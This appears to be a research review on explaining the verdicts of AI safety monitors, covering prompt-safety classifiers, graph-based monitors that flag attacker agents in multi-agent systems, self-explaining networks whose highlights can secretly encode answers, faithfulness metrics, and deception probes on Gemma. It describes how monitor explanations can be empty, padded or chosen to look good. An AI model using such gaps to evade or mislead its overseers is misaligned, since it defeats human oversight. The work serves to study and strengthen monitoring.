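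In a small check against human judgment, one expert marked the unsafe words in 50 prompts from each dataset. The expert's agreement with GPT-4o-mini was moderate (Cohen's kappa between 0.44 and 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and most disagreements were about where a phrase began or ended. Measured against the expert's labels, the largest LEG had F1 scores of 66, 58 and 50, while GPT-4o-mini scored 53, 55 and 51 when prompted directly. LEG therefore somewhat outperformed its teacher on two datasets, though with only one annotator, the check can't measure how much people disagree.

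Islam and Surdeanu also tested faithfulness by masking the words LEG had most confidently labeled unsafe and classifying the prompts again. On AEGIS2.0, the F1 score for detecting unsafe prompts fell from 87.8 to 66.1 with one word masked, 50.3 with two and 37.8 with three. They conclude that the explanations are faithful.

The drop is large, but it would probably occur even if the highlights were unrelated to LEG's reasoning. Without "kill", the prompt "How to kill someone?" is harmless, so a good classifier should change its verdict. The test counts that change as an error because it keeps the original label. Masking any list of the dangerous words in a prompt, even one written by someone who had never used LEG, would lower the score in the same way. Islam and Surdeanu report no comparison with masking random words. It would be more informative to compare LEG's highlights with the expert's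 on the prompts where they differ, to see which words affect LEG's verdict more.

On WildGuardMix, a dataset with many adversarial prompts, masking three words lowered the score only from 88.0 to 77.7. Most of the evidence LEG used there was outside its top three words.

### A monitor that scores each word in an agent's message

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, describe XG-Guard, a graph-based monitor for the same task as G-Safeguard. It trains only on conversations without attackers and looks for agents that stray from the subject. A text encoder computes one vector for each agent's whole message and one for each token in it, and graph networks add information from the agents that send it messages. XG-Guard averages these vectors over all the agents to represent the theme of the conversation, then measures how far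 each message and each token lies from that theme. An agent's score is

s = S + C · T.

S is the distance of the whole message from the theme, and T is the average distance of its tokens from the theme, both rescaled to be comparable. C is the covariance between the two kinds of score, which is negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. The explanation assigns each token a value of C times its distance from the theme.

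Unlike LEG's word labels, these token values are part of the calculation that produces the score, but they cover only one term of it. If S is 2, T is 1 and C is 0.5, the agent's score is 2.5, and the tokens account for 0.5 of that. The other 2 is S, which XG-Guard does not divide among the words.

The token values can also hide another agent's influence, because every token's vector includes the same contribution from the whole message and from neighbouring agents' messages. If a neighbour's message makes an agent look suspicious, XG-Guard spreads the effect across the agent's own words and doesn't highlight any edge, so the overseer can't tell whether the agent's words or its neighbour's raised the score.

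XG-Guard detects attackers well. Across six attack tests and four ways of connecting the agents, it scored a randomly chosen attacker higher than a randomly chosen normal agent between 87% and almost 100% of the time. In these tests it labeled the three highest-scoring agents as attackers, so whether it flagged an agent also depended on the other agents' scores, which the words highlighted for that agent can't show.

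Pan and colleagues present the explanations only as coloured examples. The highlighted phrases, such as "should be accepted as accurate" and "find the personal details", look right, but Pan and colleagues did not compare the highlights with human labels or test their faithfulness. Removing the token part of the monitor lowered detection of tool attacks from 99.6% to 90.7% in groups connected as a tree. This supports the explanations only indirectly, because it shows that the token scores help the monitor but not that the highlighted words matter more than the others. A developer could test whether they do by deleting those words from the message and ranking the agents again.

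Some highlights fall on punctuation marks. Pan and colleagues explain that the encoder stores information about nearby words at those positions, much as De Cao and colleagues found for BERT's special tokens. Building the explanation into the monitor doesn't solve this problem, because it arises in the encoder underneath.

### An explanation that only encodes the answer

A stricter design makes the decision depend on the explanation. In this two-stage model, an extractor selects part of the input, and a classifier receives only that part. DeYoung and colleagues regard this design as faithful by construction. However, *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a model can be perfectly accurate while its explanations are uninformative.

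In their example, each graph contains up to 100 red and blue nodes, and the task is to decide whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, connected to nothing. These two nodes are the same in every graph, so they carry no information about the answer.

Suppose the extractor counts the colours itself. It selects the violet node if there are more blue nodes than red, and the green node otherwise. The classifier then only has to learn that violet means "more blue" and green means "not more blue". Every answer is correct, and the classifier receives only the highlighted node. But the extractor decides using the red and blue nodes, and none of them appear in the explanation. A person reading it would wrongly conclude that green and violet nodes matter to the task.

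Azzolin and colleagues call the green and violet nodes an anchor set, which has one node for each possible answer, all present in every graph. They prove that when an anchor set exists, such explanations achieve the best possible value of the training objective for five published designs (GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN). The proof assumes that the graph fully determines the correct answer, the extractor's scores take only their highest or lowest value, and the explanation contains at least one node.

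For SMGNN the reason is easy to calculate. Its training objective adds up three terms: the classification error, a penalty for scores between 0 and 1, and a size penalty of

λ · (number of highlighted nodes) / (number of nodes).

In a graph with 30 blue nodes, 20 red, one green and one violet, and with λ set to 0.4, an honest explanation that highlights all 50 red and blue nodes has a size penalty of 0.4 · 50/52, or about 0.38. The code highlights only one node, so its penalty is 0.4 · 1/52, or about 0.008. Both give correct answers, so training favours the code because its penalty is smaller.

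A chatbot monitor already has an anchor set, because the software wraps every prompt in the same special markers. In a group of agents, a planner and a summariser that take part in every conversation could serve the same purpose. Excluding such parts from the highlights would not fully solve the problem, because Azzolin and colleagues extend the result to larger pieces that need not occur in every graph, as long as each graph contains at least one piece assigned to its answer and no piece is larger than the true explanation. A code could therefore consist of ordinary words that an overseer finds believable.

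Swapping the two nodes gives an equally good code, with green for "more blue" and violet for the opposite. So if developers retrain the monitor from different starting weights and the same highlight now accompanies the opposite verdict, the highlight is probably a code.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, had described the same problem for methods that train a selector and a predictor together. One such method, L2X, classified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy while showing the predictor only one pixel. The pixel's position can encode the digit, even though its brightness can't identify it. Choosing one of 784 pixels can convey up to 9.6 bits of information, and naming one of ten digits takes only 3.3. Jethani and colleagues prove that, if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution for these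 methods selects at most one feature. An 11-word prompt offers more than enough choices to encode a yes-or-no verdict.

They also prove that such methods leave out features that only determine which other features matter. Their example is a blood test for heart injury. If the result is abnormal, heart scans best predict whether a patient will die, while a chest X-ray might be more useful if it is normal. The selector can highlight either the scan or the X-ray, and the predictor can infer the test result from this choice, so the blood test itself never appears in the explanation. A monitor might similarly apply different rules to fiction and to technical questions, and its highlights would then omit the features it used to identify the type of request.

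### Testing scores on explanations known to be empty

Developers can also plant empty explanations on purpose with little or no loss of accuracy, which is a risk when an outside company supplies the monitor. Azzolin and colleagues tested whether fidelity scores would detect such explanations by applying the scores to networks whose explanations they knew to be unrelated to the decision. A sufficiency score rejects an explanation if changing the rest of the graph changes the decision, and a necessity score rejects it if changing the explanation leaves the decision the same.

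The table shows the percentage of empty explanations that each score rejected, as a range over three network designs. Higher is better.

| Data | Fid+ | Fid− | Robust Fid− | Suf | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | 15–27 | 12–32 | 0–11 | 0–3 | 48–49 |
| Digits as graphs | 38–58 | 65–93 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| MUTAG (molecules) | 4–5 | 21–70 | 70–75 | 99 | 94–97 |
| Short texts | 9–44 | 8–51 | 4–14 | 7–14 | 49–62 |

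Fid+ accepted at least 95% of the empty explanations on MUTAG, where the task is to predict whether a molecule causes mutations. Fid+ measures whether an explanation is necessary to the classifier, and a code is necessary to the classifier that reads it. Removing the green node removes the classifier's signal, so its output may well change. The masking test that Islam and Surdeanu used also measures necessity. LEG's word labels can't be a code, because its prompt classifier never receives them, but passing a necessity test is limited evidence for any self-explaining monitor.

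The sufficiency scores failed for other reasons. Robust Fid− removes only edges, which don't affect colour counts. Suf replaces the rest of the graph with the rest of another graph that has the same label, so on the colour task the majority usually stays the same. Fid− feeds the highlighted node back on its own. If that node is green, the input has no red or blue nodes. Blue therefore doesn't outnumber red, so an ideal extractor selects green again, and the explanation passes because the decision hasn't changed.

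Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which allows all of these changes at once. For an explanation R of a graph G,

EST(R, G) = the maximum of d(f(G), f(G′)) over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G.

Here f is the whole network, including the extractor, and d measures how much its output changes. We keep the highlighted part, delete any selection of the other nodes and edges, and record the largest change we can cause. We must run the extractor again each time, because an auditor who tested only the classifier would find that the green node always produces the same answer.

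Nobody can try every selection, so Azzolin and colleagues sample 50 at random, keeping each node outside the explanation with a probability of one half. This sampling explains why EST rejected only about half of the empty explanations on the colour task. Suppose a graph has 60 blue and 40 red nodes and the network counts perfectly. A random half has at least as many red nodes as blue ones about 2.8% of the time, so 50 samples have a 76% chance of changing the decision. With 70 blue and 30 red nodes, 50 samples have a 0.2% chance. Larger samples raised EST's rejection rate to about 65% for one network. A search for selections that change the decision should do much better, since deleting all the blue nodes would change it.

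EST is designed to err on the side of rejection. A graph with half its nodes missing may be out-of-distribution, and that alone may change the decision. But when tested on explanations that did contain everything relevant, EST correctly recognised them as sound, while Suf wrongly rejected them. This makes Suf's 99% on MUTAG less impressive.

EST can't detect padding. An explanation that highlights the entire input always passes because there is nothing left to delete, so an overseer who used EST would also need to limit the length of explanations. For a monitor that depends on a language model's activations, 50 samples would require running that model 50 more times for each flag.

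### When ordinary training produces empty explanations

The theorem shows that a code is one of the best solutions for these designs, but training might still produce a different one. Azzolin and colleagues trained three designs with their normal objectives, choosing settings that favour short explanations. The table covers the ten cases in which the network learned the task. The descriptions of the highlights come from example runs.

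| Data | Network | Highlights | Accuracy (%) | Rejected by EST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | SMGNN | green and violet nodes for one answer, nothing for the other | 98.9 | 87 |
| Red and blue nodes | DIR | violet node for one answer, a blue node for the other | 98.0 | 70 |
| Red and blue nodes | GSAT | one red node or one blue node | 100.0 | 59 |
| Digits as graphs | SMGNN | background | 86.8 | 99.5 |
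| Digits as graphs | GSAT | the digit and some background | 94.7 | 2 |
| MUTAG | SMGNN | single, weakly informative atoms | 77.9 | 75 |
| MUTAG | GSAT | single, weakly informative atoms | 80.6 | 65 |
| Short texts | DIR | punctuation and very common words | 82.5 | 50 |
| Short texts | SMGNN | emotional words | 83.0 | 4 |
| Short texts | GSAT | the whole text | 84.0 | 0 |

EST rejected about half or more of the explanations in seven of the ten cases, so empty or badly incomplete explanations are a practical risk. In the first row, the network used an empty highlight as one of its two signals.

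GSAT's result on the colour task would be harder for an overseer to notice, because a blue node looks like a sensible reason for the answer "more blue". The network had to count all the red and blue nodes, and the explanation hides this, as GNNExplainer's did on the star graphs of Schlichtkrull and colleagues. In one training run, Fid− rejected 0.9% of these explanations, while EST rejected 58.7%.

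Of these tasks, classifying short texts as positive or negative is the closest to monitoring prompts, and the results depended on the design. SMGNN highlighted sensible words that contained nearly all the information needed to classify the text, while DIR classified about as accurately but highlighted punctuation. A developer could not have detected this difference from accuracy alone, so each trained monitor needs its own check.

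### Which designs avoid the problem

The theorem doesn't cover DIR or another design called SUNNY, because both keep a fixed share of the nodes instead of penalising size. But DIR still produced codes when Azzolin and colleagues set this share very low. On the colour task, they reduced it from 50% to 1%, and accuracy fell by only about two points. A larger share leaves room for the real evidence, but the highlights take longer to review.

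Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, also found that pressure for short explanations can do harm. When they fed a self-explaining network's explanation back into the network, it often produced a different one. This is probably because some edges in the graph carry a stable signal of their own, while the scores of others depend on surrounding edges, which the first explanation has weakened. As they increased the penalty on explanation size for one network, even the edges known to be important became unstable, and accuracy fell from at least 95% to 81%.

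They propose a correction that needs no retraining. If an edge's score is m₁ in the first explanation and m₂ in the second, its corrected score is

m₁ · (1 − η · |m₁ − m₂|), or zero if this is negative,

where η sets the strength of the correction. With η = 1, an edge that drops from 0.8 to 0.2 ends up at 0.32, below an edge that stays at 0.7. The second run adds only 4% to 6% to the computing time, and the corrected explanations agreed better with the known answers. However, stability does not rule out a code. When the ideal extractor in the colour example runs again on a lone green node, it selects green again, so the correction leaves that explanation unchanged.

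REAL-X, a method from Jethani and colleagues, addresses the code by first training a predictor to give the correct label from inputs with random parts missing. The selector is then trained to choose features that help this predictor. Because the gaps were random, the predictor never learned to infer the label from their pattern. A companion method, EVAL-X, uses a predictor trained in the same way to check explanations from other systems. It would expose L2X's single pixels, which carry almost no information about the digit once their positions stop working as a code. Retraining tests such as ROAR lack this protection, so the new model can learn the code.

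Azzolin and colleagues doubt that this works for graphs, because deleting nodes can change the correct answer. If a graph has three blue nodes and two red ones, keeping each node with a probability of one half leaves more blue than red only half the time, yet the training label remains "more blue". Jethani and colleagues accept this mismatch because the predictor is supposed to learn how uncertain the answer is when parts are missing. In practice, though, such training provides a weak signal on counting tasks. Azzolin and colleagues also cite later work in which researchers got EVAL-X to accept empty explanations.

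Another drawback for overseers is that EVAL-X judges highlights by how well they predict the true label. If a probe wrongly relied on company names, a highlight on "Equifax" would score badly even though it correctly showed what the probe used.

A monitor can also avoid codes by having no separate extractor. LEG does this, but its word labels then have no guaranteed connection to its verdict. XG-Guard's token values contribute to its score but explain only part of it. In the averaging probe that Kramár and colleagues tested, the token shares add up to the whole logit, and there is no second network that could receive a code. But this probe did badly on long prompts, and a large share at one token may come from earlier words.

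## Whether explanations recover reasons known in advance

Schlichtkrull and colleagues could grade explanations of their star-graph network because they knew which edges it had to count. Many designers of graph benchmarks seek the same advantage by planting a motif (a small pattern of nodes and edges) and making the correct label depend on it. An explanation scores well if it highlights the motif.

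Checking explanations against reasons known in advance can give a faithful explanation a bad grade, even though this check looks like the most direct way to settle the argument over masks. The designers control only what determines the correct label, and a trained network may predict that label from something else.

### Planting a motif and scoring the overlap

The best-known benchmark is BA-Shapes. Its designers attach 80 five-node "houses" to a random graph of 300 nodes, then add random edges as noise (Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues, 2021, *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*). A network must predict whether each node is at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or not part of one. For a house node, the explanation counted as correct is the six edges of its house.

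Early results looked excellent. In *Preserve, Promote, or Attack?* (2021), GNNExplainer achieved a ROC AUC of 0.925 on BA-Shapes. ROC AUC is the probability that the explainer ranks a random motif edge above a random other edge, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

An explanation can have a high ROC AUC and still be useless. Suppose a graph has 1,000 edges, six of them in the motif, and a method ranks ten wrong edges above those six. Each motif edge still outranks 984 of the 994 other edges, so the ROC AUC is 0.99. But if the explanation shows only the top six edges, all six are wrong. For shoulder nodes, Himmelhuber and colleagues measured a ROC AUC of 0.98 for GNNExplainer, but only 0.51 on a score based on precision and recall.

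They also object that researchers set the length of the explanation to the size of the motif, which nobody would know for a real flag. When they cut GNNExplainer's masks to their final size, the network's prediction changed for 19% of nodes.

### The benchmarks of 2022 and 2023

In *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) tried to build better datasets for which the correct explanations are known in advance. Their generator, ShapeGGen, makes many copies of a motif, adds nodes to each copy, and joins the resulting pieces. A node's label depends on how many motifs touch its immediate neighbourhood. In the standard dataset, SG-BASE, the motifs are house-shaped, and the network must distinguish nodes near one house from nodes near two. ShapeGGen is part of GraphXAI, a library that also includes molecular datasets for which chemists know the relevant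 atoms.

Each method highlights the top 25% of nodes, and the agreement score is

agreement = correct highlights / (correct highlights + wrong highlights + missed nodes).

If the answer has three nodes and the method must highlight eight, even a perfect ranking scores only 3/8, so the comparison with random highlights is more informative than the raw score. Agarwal and colleagues also measured unfaithfulness, which is how much the network's output changes when only the highlighted parts keep their original values. The table shows some of their results.

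| Method | SG-BASE: agreement (higher is better) | SG-BASE: unfaithfulness (lower is better) | Benzene: agreement (higher is better) | Benzene: unfaithfulness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.148 | 0.579 | 0.108 | 0.513 |
| Gradients | 0.193 | 0.392 | 0.122 | 0.262 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.142 | 0.545 | 0.044 | 0.182 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.102 | 0.534 | 0.129 | 0.444 |
| PGExplainer | 0.194 | 0.557 | 0.169 | 0.375 |
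| SubgraphX | 0.324 | 0.254 | 0.371 | 0.513 |

SubgraphX, which runs a tree search over subgraphs and rates them by their Shapley values, did clearly better than the other methods on SG-BASE, where GNNExplainer agreed with the answer key less than random highlights did. On Benzene, the agreement and faithfulness scores conflict. SubgraphX found the benzene ring most often, but its highlights preserved the network's output no better than random ones. Integrated gradients had the worst agreement and the best faithfulness. The network may recognise benzene without using the whole ring, or the unfaithfulness score may be unreliable because the altered molecules are unlike those the network was trained on, but we can't tell which from these scores.

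SubgraphX didn't succeed on all molecules either. On a set where the answer combines fluoride with a carbonyl group, its agreement with the answer was 0.008, while random highlights scored 0.087. *Graph Neural Network Causal Explanation via Neural Causal Models* (2024) later reported that no existing method had found any exactly correct subgraphs on its real-world data.

*GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) scored explanations without answer keys by combining Fid+ and Fid− into one score, so it could also test methods on ten real datasets. On the synthetic graphs, the best method was personalised PageRank, which ranks nodes by how often a random walk starting from the explained node visits them. PageRank never runs the network, so its ranking can't depend on what the network relies on. A good result on these graphs is therefore weak evidence that a method reveals a network's reasons.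 Gradient methods did better on real graphs with complex structure.

*GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023) compared seven methods that look for sufficient subgraphs and four that look for the smallest change that flips a prediction. No method was best in every test, and all of them gave unstable explanations when the graphs contained noise. RCExplainer did very well on the molecules of MUTAG but poorly on Graph-SST2, which turns sentences from film reviews into graphs. Of the study's datasets, Graph-SST2 most resembles a text monitor's input, with about ten nodes per graph and 768 numbers per node. Developers of such a monitor should therefore not choose a method because it did well on molecules.

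### When the answer key is wrong

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer raised the main objection to planted motifs in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). As Agarwal and colleagues summarise it, the network may have learned only one of several patterns that are each enough to predict the label. An inaccurate network may not have learned the motif at all. Some motifs are also so easy to find that even a trivial method highlights them.

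In BA-Shapes, for example, Himmelhuber and colleagues found that the network could usually classify shoulder nodes correctly from just the triangle at the top of the house or the square at the bottom, with about as much certainty as from the whole house. When the triangle is enough, an explanation that highlights only the triangle is correct, but it includes just three of the six edges in the answer key, so its agreement score is 0.5.

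High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network has learned the motif. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) examines a network that detects groups of four fully connected nodes with 99.64% accuracy. The network had apparently learned a looser rule that seven other patterns also satisfy, and it was likely to misclassify graphs containing them. A faithful explanation would reveal the looser rule, but it would be scored as wrong against the answer key.

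ShapeGGen doesn't entirely remove the problem. In SG-BASE, 4 of each node's 11 features also correlate with its label, so a network could make some of its predictions without detecting houses. GNNExplainer's low agreement score may partly reflect this.

However, *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* reports that a score for necessity and sufficiency ranked methods in much the same order as the answer key did on BA-Shapes, on a similar benchmark with ring-shaped motifs and on one set of molecules. The Benzene results show that this agreement can't be assumed elsewhere. Before using an answer key, a developer should check that the network depends on the motif. A retraining test such as *GInX-Eval* can't show this.

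### Comparing explanations with the network's own behaviour

In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) reject answer keys because they think explanations should match the network's behaviour, even when that behaviour differs from what humans expect. They generated about two million explanations by running eight explanation methods on ten tasks, which involved classifying or scoring the nodes and edges of five graphs.

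They measure running time and three other qualities:

- Stability compares two explanations of the same prediction. It equals 1 − ‖a − b‖/2, where a and b are the two lists of weights, each rescaled to length 1.
- Effective compactness is the number of edges or features that have to be changed, starting with the highest-ranked, before the prediction changes. It stops at 100.
- Pertinence compares the explanation's ranking with random orders. After each removal, the explanation wins if the output has fallen further than it has in the random order. Pertinence is the share of steps it wins, averaged over many random orders.

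The table shows pertinence for four of the methods on the classification tasks.

| Method | Nodes: ranking edges | Edges: ranking edges | Nodes: ranking features | Edges: ranking features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

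Nerini and colleagues recommend Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input value by its gradient. It takes at most 0.03 seconds, compared with about one to three seconds for GNNExplainer. The team advises against GraphMask, which is surprising given its near-perfect result on the star graphs. However, that result came from training one masking network on many graphs.

Both mask methods were fairly stable, with GNNExplainer scoring at least 0.96. This is compatible with Di Mauro and colleagues' finding that repeated runs often produced rankings with little in common, because stability compares weights, not rankings. If one run gives three edges the weights 0.52, 0.48 and 0.50, and another gives them 0.48, 0.52 and 0.50, the most and least important edges change places, but stability is still 0.97. An overseer who sees only the top few edges could therefore get a different explanation each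 time, even from a method with an excellent stability score.

Pertinence also needs careful reading, because ties count as losses. Suppose an agent receives 12 messages, three of them contain the same planted instruction, and any one of the three keeps the monitor's score high. A perfect explanation ranks those three first. Removing the first two changes nothing, so those steps tie with the random order, and only the third removal beats it. The perfect explanation therefore gets a pertinence of about 0.33. A random ranking would score about 0.05, so the measure still separates good explanations from bad ones, but 0.5 is not the chance level. Nerini and colleagues acknowledge that ties lower the scores, yet they recommend rejecting explanations below 0.5, a rule that would reject correct explanations of a monitor with backup reasons.

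Ties can't explain why gradient methods did so much better than masks on the same predictions. GNNExplainer uses gradients through the network, although Nerini and colleagues suggest that it did worse because it lacks access to the network's internals and relies on random perturbations. A more likely reason is that Input×Gradient directly estimates how much the output would fall if an input became zero. That estimate is exact for a linear model and probably quite good for the two-layer networks in this study, but it may be worse for deeper monitors. The comparison also leaves out PGExplainer and SubgraphX, partly because of software licences, so we don't know whether Input×Gradient would beat the winner on SG-BASE.

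### Teams of coordinating agents

The study closest to monitoring a group of AI agents comes from robotics. In *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025) trained graph networks to control simulated teams of three, four or five robots. The robots had to reach their goals without colliding, move in formation through a narrow gap, or find a landmark. Every robot could send messages to every other, and the explanations had to identify which of these connections influenced the team's actions.

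Kailas and colleagues scored explanations by Fid+ minus Fid−, so a higher score is better. GNNExplainer generally did best, the networks' own attention weights came next, and GraphMask did worst. They think GraphMask scores poorly because it must either keep or drop each connection, while the other two can give connections partial weight.

Adding a training penalty that encourages each robot to concentrate its attention on a few others made attention weights the best explanation on all three tasks. Results for GNNExplainer were mixed. The robots performed about as well as before. The success rate rose from 80% to 90% in the navigation task with five robots, and fell from 92% to 87% in the search task with three.

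A developer could train a graph-based monitor with the same penalty. But each of these networks has only one attention layer, so its weights show directly how much one robot's message counts for another. In G-Safeguard, a message can also reach an agent indirectly, through a third agent. The robots' messages also come from positions and speeds, not from text. The study shows which method scores best, but not whether that method finds the right connections, because nobody planted a known influence in these teams.

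### Faithfulness scores that disagree

If answer keys are unreliable, explanations have to be judged by their faithfulness scores. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) shows that these scores differ in which changes to the graph they allow and how they measure the effect on the output. The paper also proves that two versions of the score can differ by the full range of the scale for the same explanation.

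One experiment compared the explanations of two self-explaining designs, LECI and GSAT. When the test could replace the part of the graph outside the explanation with parts of another graph, LECI scored higher on sufficiency, by 81 to 78. When the test only deleted random edges, GSAT scored higher, by 84 to 82. These gaps are about as large as the error margins, so the reversal is weaker evidence than the proof. But an outside supplier could choose whichever version of the test makes its monitor look best, so overseers should ask how a supplier calculated its score.

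Common necessity scores also fail to penalise padding. If an agent has 12 incoming messages and only one affects the monitor, an explanation that highlights just that message gets the same Fid+ score as one that highlights all 12. This is because Fid+ removes everything highlighted, so the important message disappears in both cases. Azzolin and colleagues instead delete a fixed number of highlighted edges (here, messages), chosen at random. With one deletion, the short explanation always loses the important message, while the padded one loses it only one time in 12. For real explanations from GSAT, increasing the share of highlighted edges from 30% to 90% raised robust Fid+ from 18 to 21 but lowered Azzolin and colleagues' score from 54 to 34.

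The paper also proves that demanding perfect faithfulness can make explanations useless. If a network never maps two different inputs to the same internal vector, every part of the input that can reach the output affects the output at least slightly. A perfectly faithful explanation must therefore highlight all of those parts. In a group where all agents talk to each other, that could mean highlighting every message.

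### What carries over to a graph-based monitor

In BA-Shapes, the evidence is a pattern of connections, and the nodes carry no useful information of their own. A monitor like G-Safeguard instead has to detect an instruction planted in the text of a message, and the connections mainly determine whom it reaches. An explanation method's success at finding the house-shaped patterns in BA-Shapes is therefore a poor guide to how well it would explain such a monitor's decisions.

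Although GNNExplainer has good results on features, an overseer can't interpret the features it would pick out in this monitor. Text enters the monitor as node and edge features, and each feature is one number in a text embedding, such as number 212 of 768. To get a readable explanation, developers have to delete words or messages, recompute the embeddings and rerun the monitor.

Agent groups are small, which makes the search much easier. Five agents that all write to each other have 20 directed edges. A developer can test the removal of every single edge and every pair of edges in 210 runs, or of every subset in about a million. The graph network is also small and can reuse the stored embeddings, so GNNExplainer's shortcuts are often unnecessary. Evidence that optimizers find poor masks therefore matters less here than in large graphs. Backup reasons, replacement values and conflicting scores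 remain problems, because the developer still has to decide what counts as a good explanation, even with an exhaustive search.

Text may also lack the small, separate reasons that motifs provide. On a dataset of short texts, Azzolin and colleagues found that self-explaining networks tended to assign similar importance across the whole graph. If a monitor combines weak evidence from many messages, no short explanation can be complete.

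### A test with a planted cue

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a graph-based monitor on a known cue in the text and checks whether explanations find it.

A researcher could simulate conversations among five agents, choose a phrase unrelated to harm, such as "under the revised schedule", and make two copies of each conversation. In one copy, an agent's message to a neighbour would contain the phrase. In the other, the same message would contain a neutral phrase of the same length. The researcher would label the neighbour "attacked" in the first copy and "safe" in the second. Both copies would also contain a decoy, an alarming message to the same neighbour, such as a request for passwords. The researcher would then train a monitor with G-Safeguard's design to predict the neighbour's label.

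This pairing answers the objection that the monitor might rely on something other than the phrase. A monitor that ignores the phrase gives both copies the same verdict, so it gets exactly one right. A monitor with accuracy a on new pairs must be right about both copies in at least 2a − 1 of the pairs. At 99% accuracy, changing the phrase therefore changes the verdict in at least 98% of pairs, and developers can grade explanations on those pairs alone. The monitor may have learned a looser version of the phrase, but the explanation should still point to the message that contains the phrase.

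In G-Safeguard, the phrase is in both the message's vector and the sender's node vector, so the answer key should accept either. To test the effect of removing the phrase, developers must delete it from the text and recompute both vectors, because recomputing only one would leave the phrase in the other.

Developers should set the length of explanations without using the number of cues. A method that highlights three of the 20 messages at random will include the right one 15% of the time. PageRank is another useful baseline because it ignores the monitor. So is a language model that reads the conversation and picks the most suspicious message, which will probably be the decoy. A method that also picks the decoy is producing plausible explanations rather than faithful ones. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* describes another check: explaining an untrained copy of the network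 with random weights. If the highlights barely change, they don't depend on anything the monitor learned.

A harder version uses two phrases from two different senders. Each conversation has four copies, containing neither phrase, only the first, only the second, or both. One monitor learns from labels that mark a conversation as "attacked" if either phrase is present, and another learns from labels that require both. Both monitors should flag the copy with both phrases, but for different reasons. A method that gives the same explanation for both monitors fails to distinguish those reasons, even if it highlights the right two messages. The same data would also test whether faithfulness scores, including the Extension Sufficiency Test, rank correct explanations above wrong ones.

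Real attacks may leave weaker traces spread over a whole conversation. To imitate this, developers could make the label depend on how many of the 20 messages contain the phrase, much like the colour counts in the star graphs. They could then measure how many of those messages each explanation method leaves out.

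## Whether the monitor's reasons are also the causes of the model's behaviour

Even a perfect explanation of why the probe raised a flag describes only the probe. It doesn't show whether the monitored model used the same information when it wrote its answer.

How much this matters depends on what developers built the monitor to detect. The probe that flagged the Equifax request is meant to detect a property of the prompt. The overseer can judge whether the user is planning an attack without knowing what Gemini's later layers did with the word "exploited". A deception probe, however, is meant to detect a property of the model itself. If it responds to something the model doesn't use, an overseer who takes its highlights as the reasons the model lied will be wrong.

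### Splitting a truth probe into features

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the reasons for a probe's outputs with the reasons for a model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model from Google, to answer incorrectly, then gave it statements about cities, inventors, chemical elements and similar subjects and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". The probe, a single direction w in the activations of layer 20, separated true statements from false ones with a ROC AUC of 0.98.

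To compare the probe with the model, they split the activations using a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, here with 16,384 entries called features. Each feature i has a fixed direction dᵢ and a strength fᵢ, which depends on the input. The probe's score is then approximately

w·h ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + …

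Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features in two ways. The probe ranking uses the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. The model ranking uses gradients to measure how much a small change in a feature's strength shifts the model's preference between "True" and "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of the top features in the probe ranking were not among the top features in the model ranking.

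They then removed features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activations and letting the model continue. Removing features near the top of both rankings (shared features) flipped 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the removals had not just broken it. The gap was smaller in a stricter test, which ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half. Removing shared features then flipped 12% of the answers, and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

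### A mask that found what the weights missed

Ranking by w·dᵢ ignores how strongly a feature is present. Suppose one feature has w·d = 2 but a typical strength of 0.1, and another has w·d = 0.5 and a typical strength of 6. The first adds 0.2 to the score and the second adds 3, yet the first ranks higher.

Tiwari and colleagues therefore also optimized a mask, which gives each feature a weight aᵢ. The masked score is the sum of aᵢfᵢ(w·dᵢ), and the loss is

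loss = (mean squared error of the masked score) / s² + 0.01 · (sum of the weights),

where s is the standard deviation of the probe's score. A feature is worth keeping only if it reduces the squared error by more than about 1% of the score's variance. The mask is the same for every statement, so it explains the probe in general and not a single flag. After training, 30 features had weights above 0.5, and the researchers removed the top 16.

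The table compares sets of 16 features, averaged over five runs.

| Features removed | Answers flipped (%) | Change in the probe's score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the mask | 17.6 | 39.9 |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1 | 4.9 |
| Top of the probe ranking | 6.1 | 16.4 |
| Top of the model ranking | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.2 |

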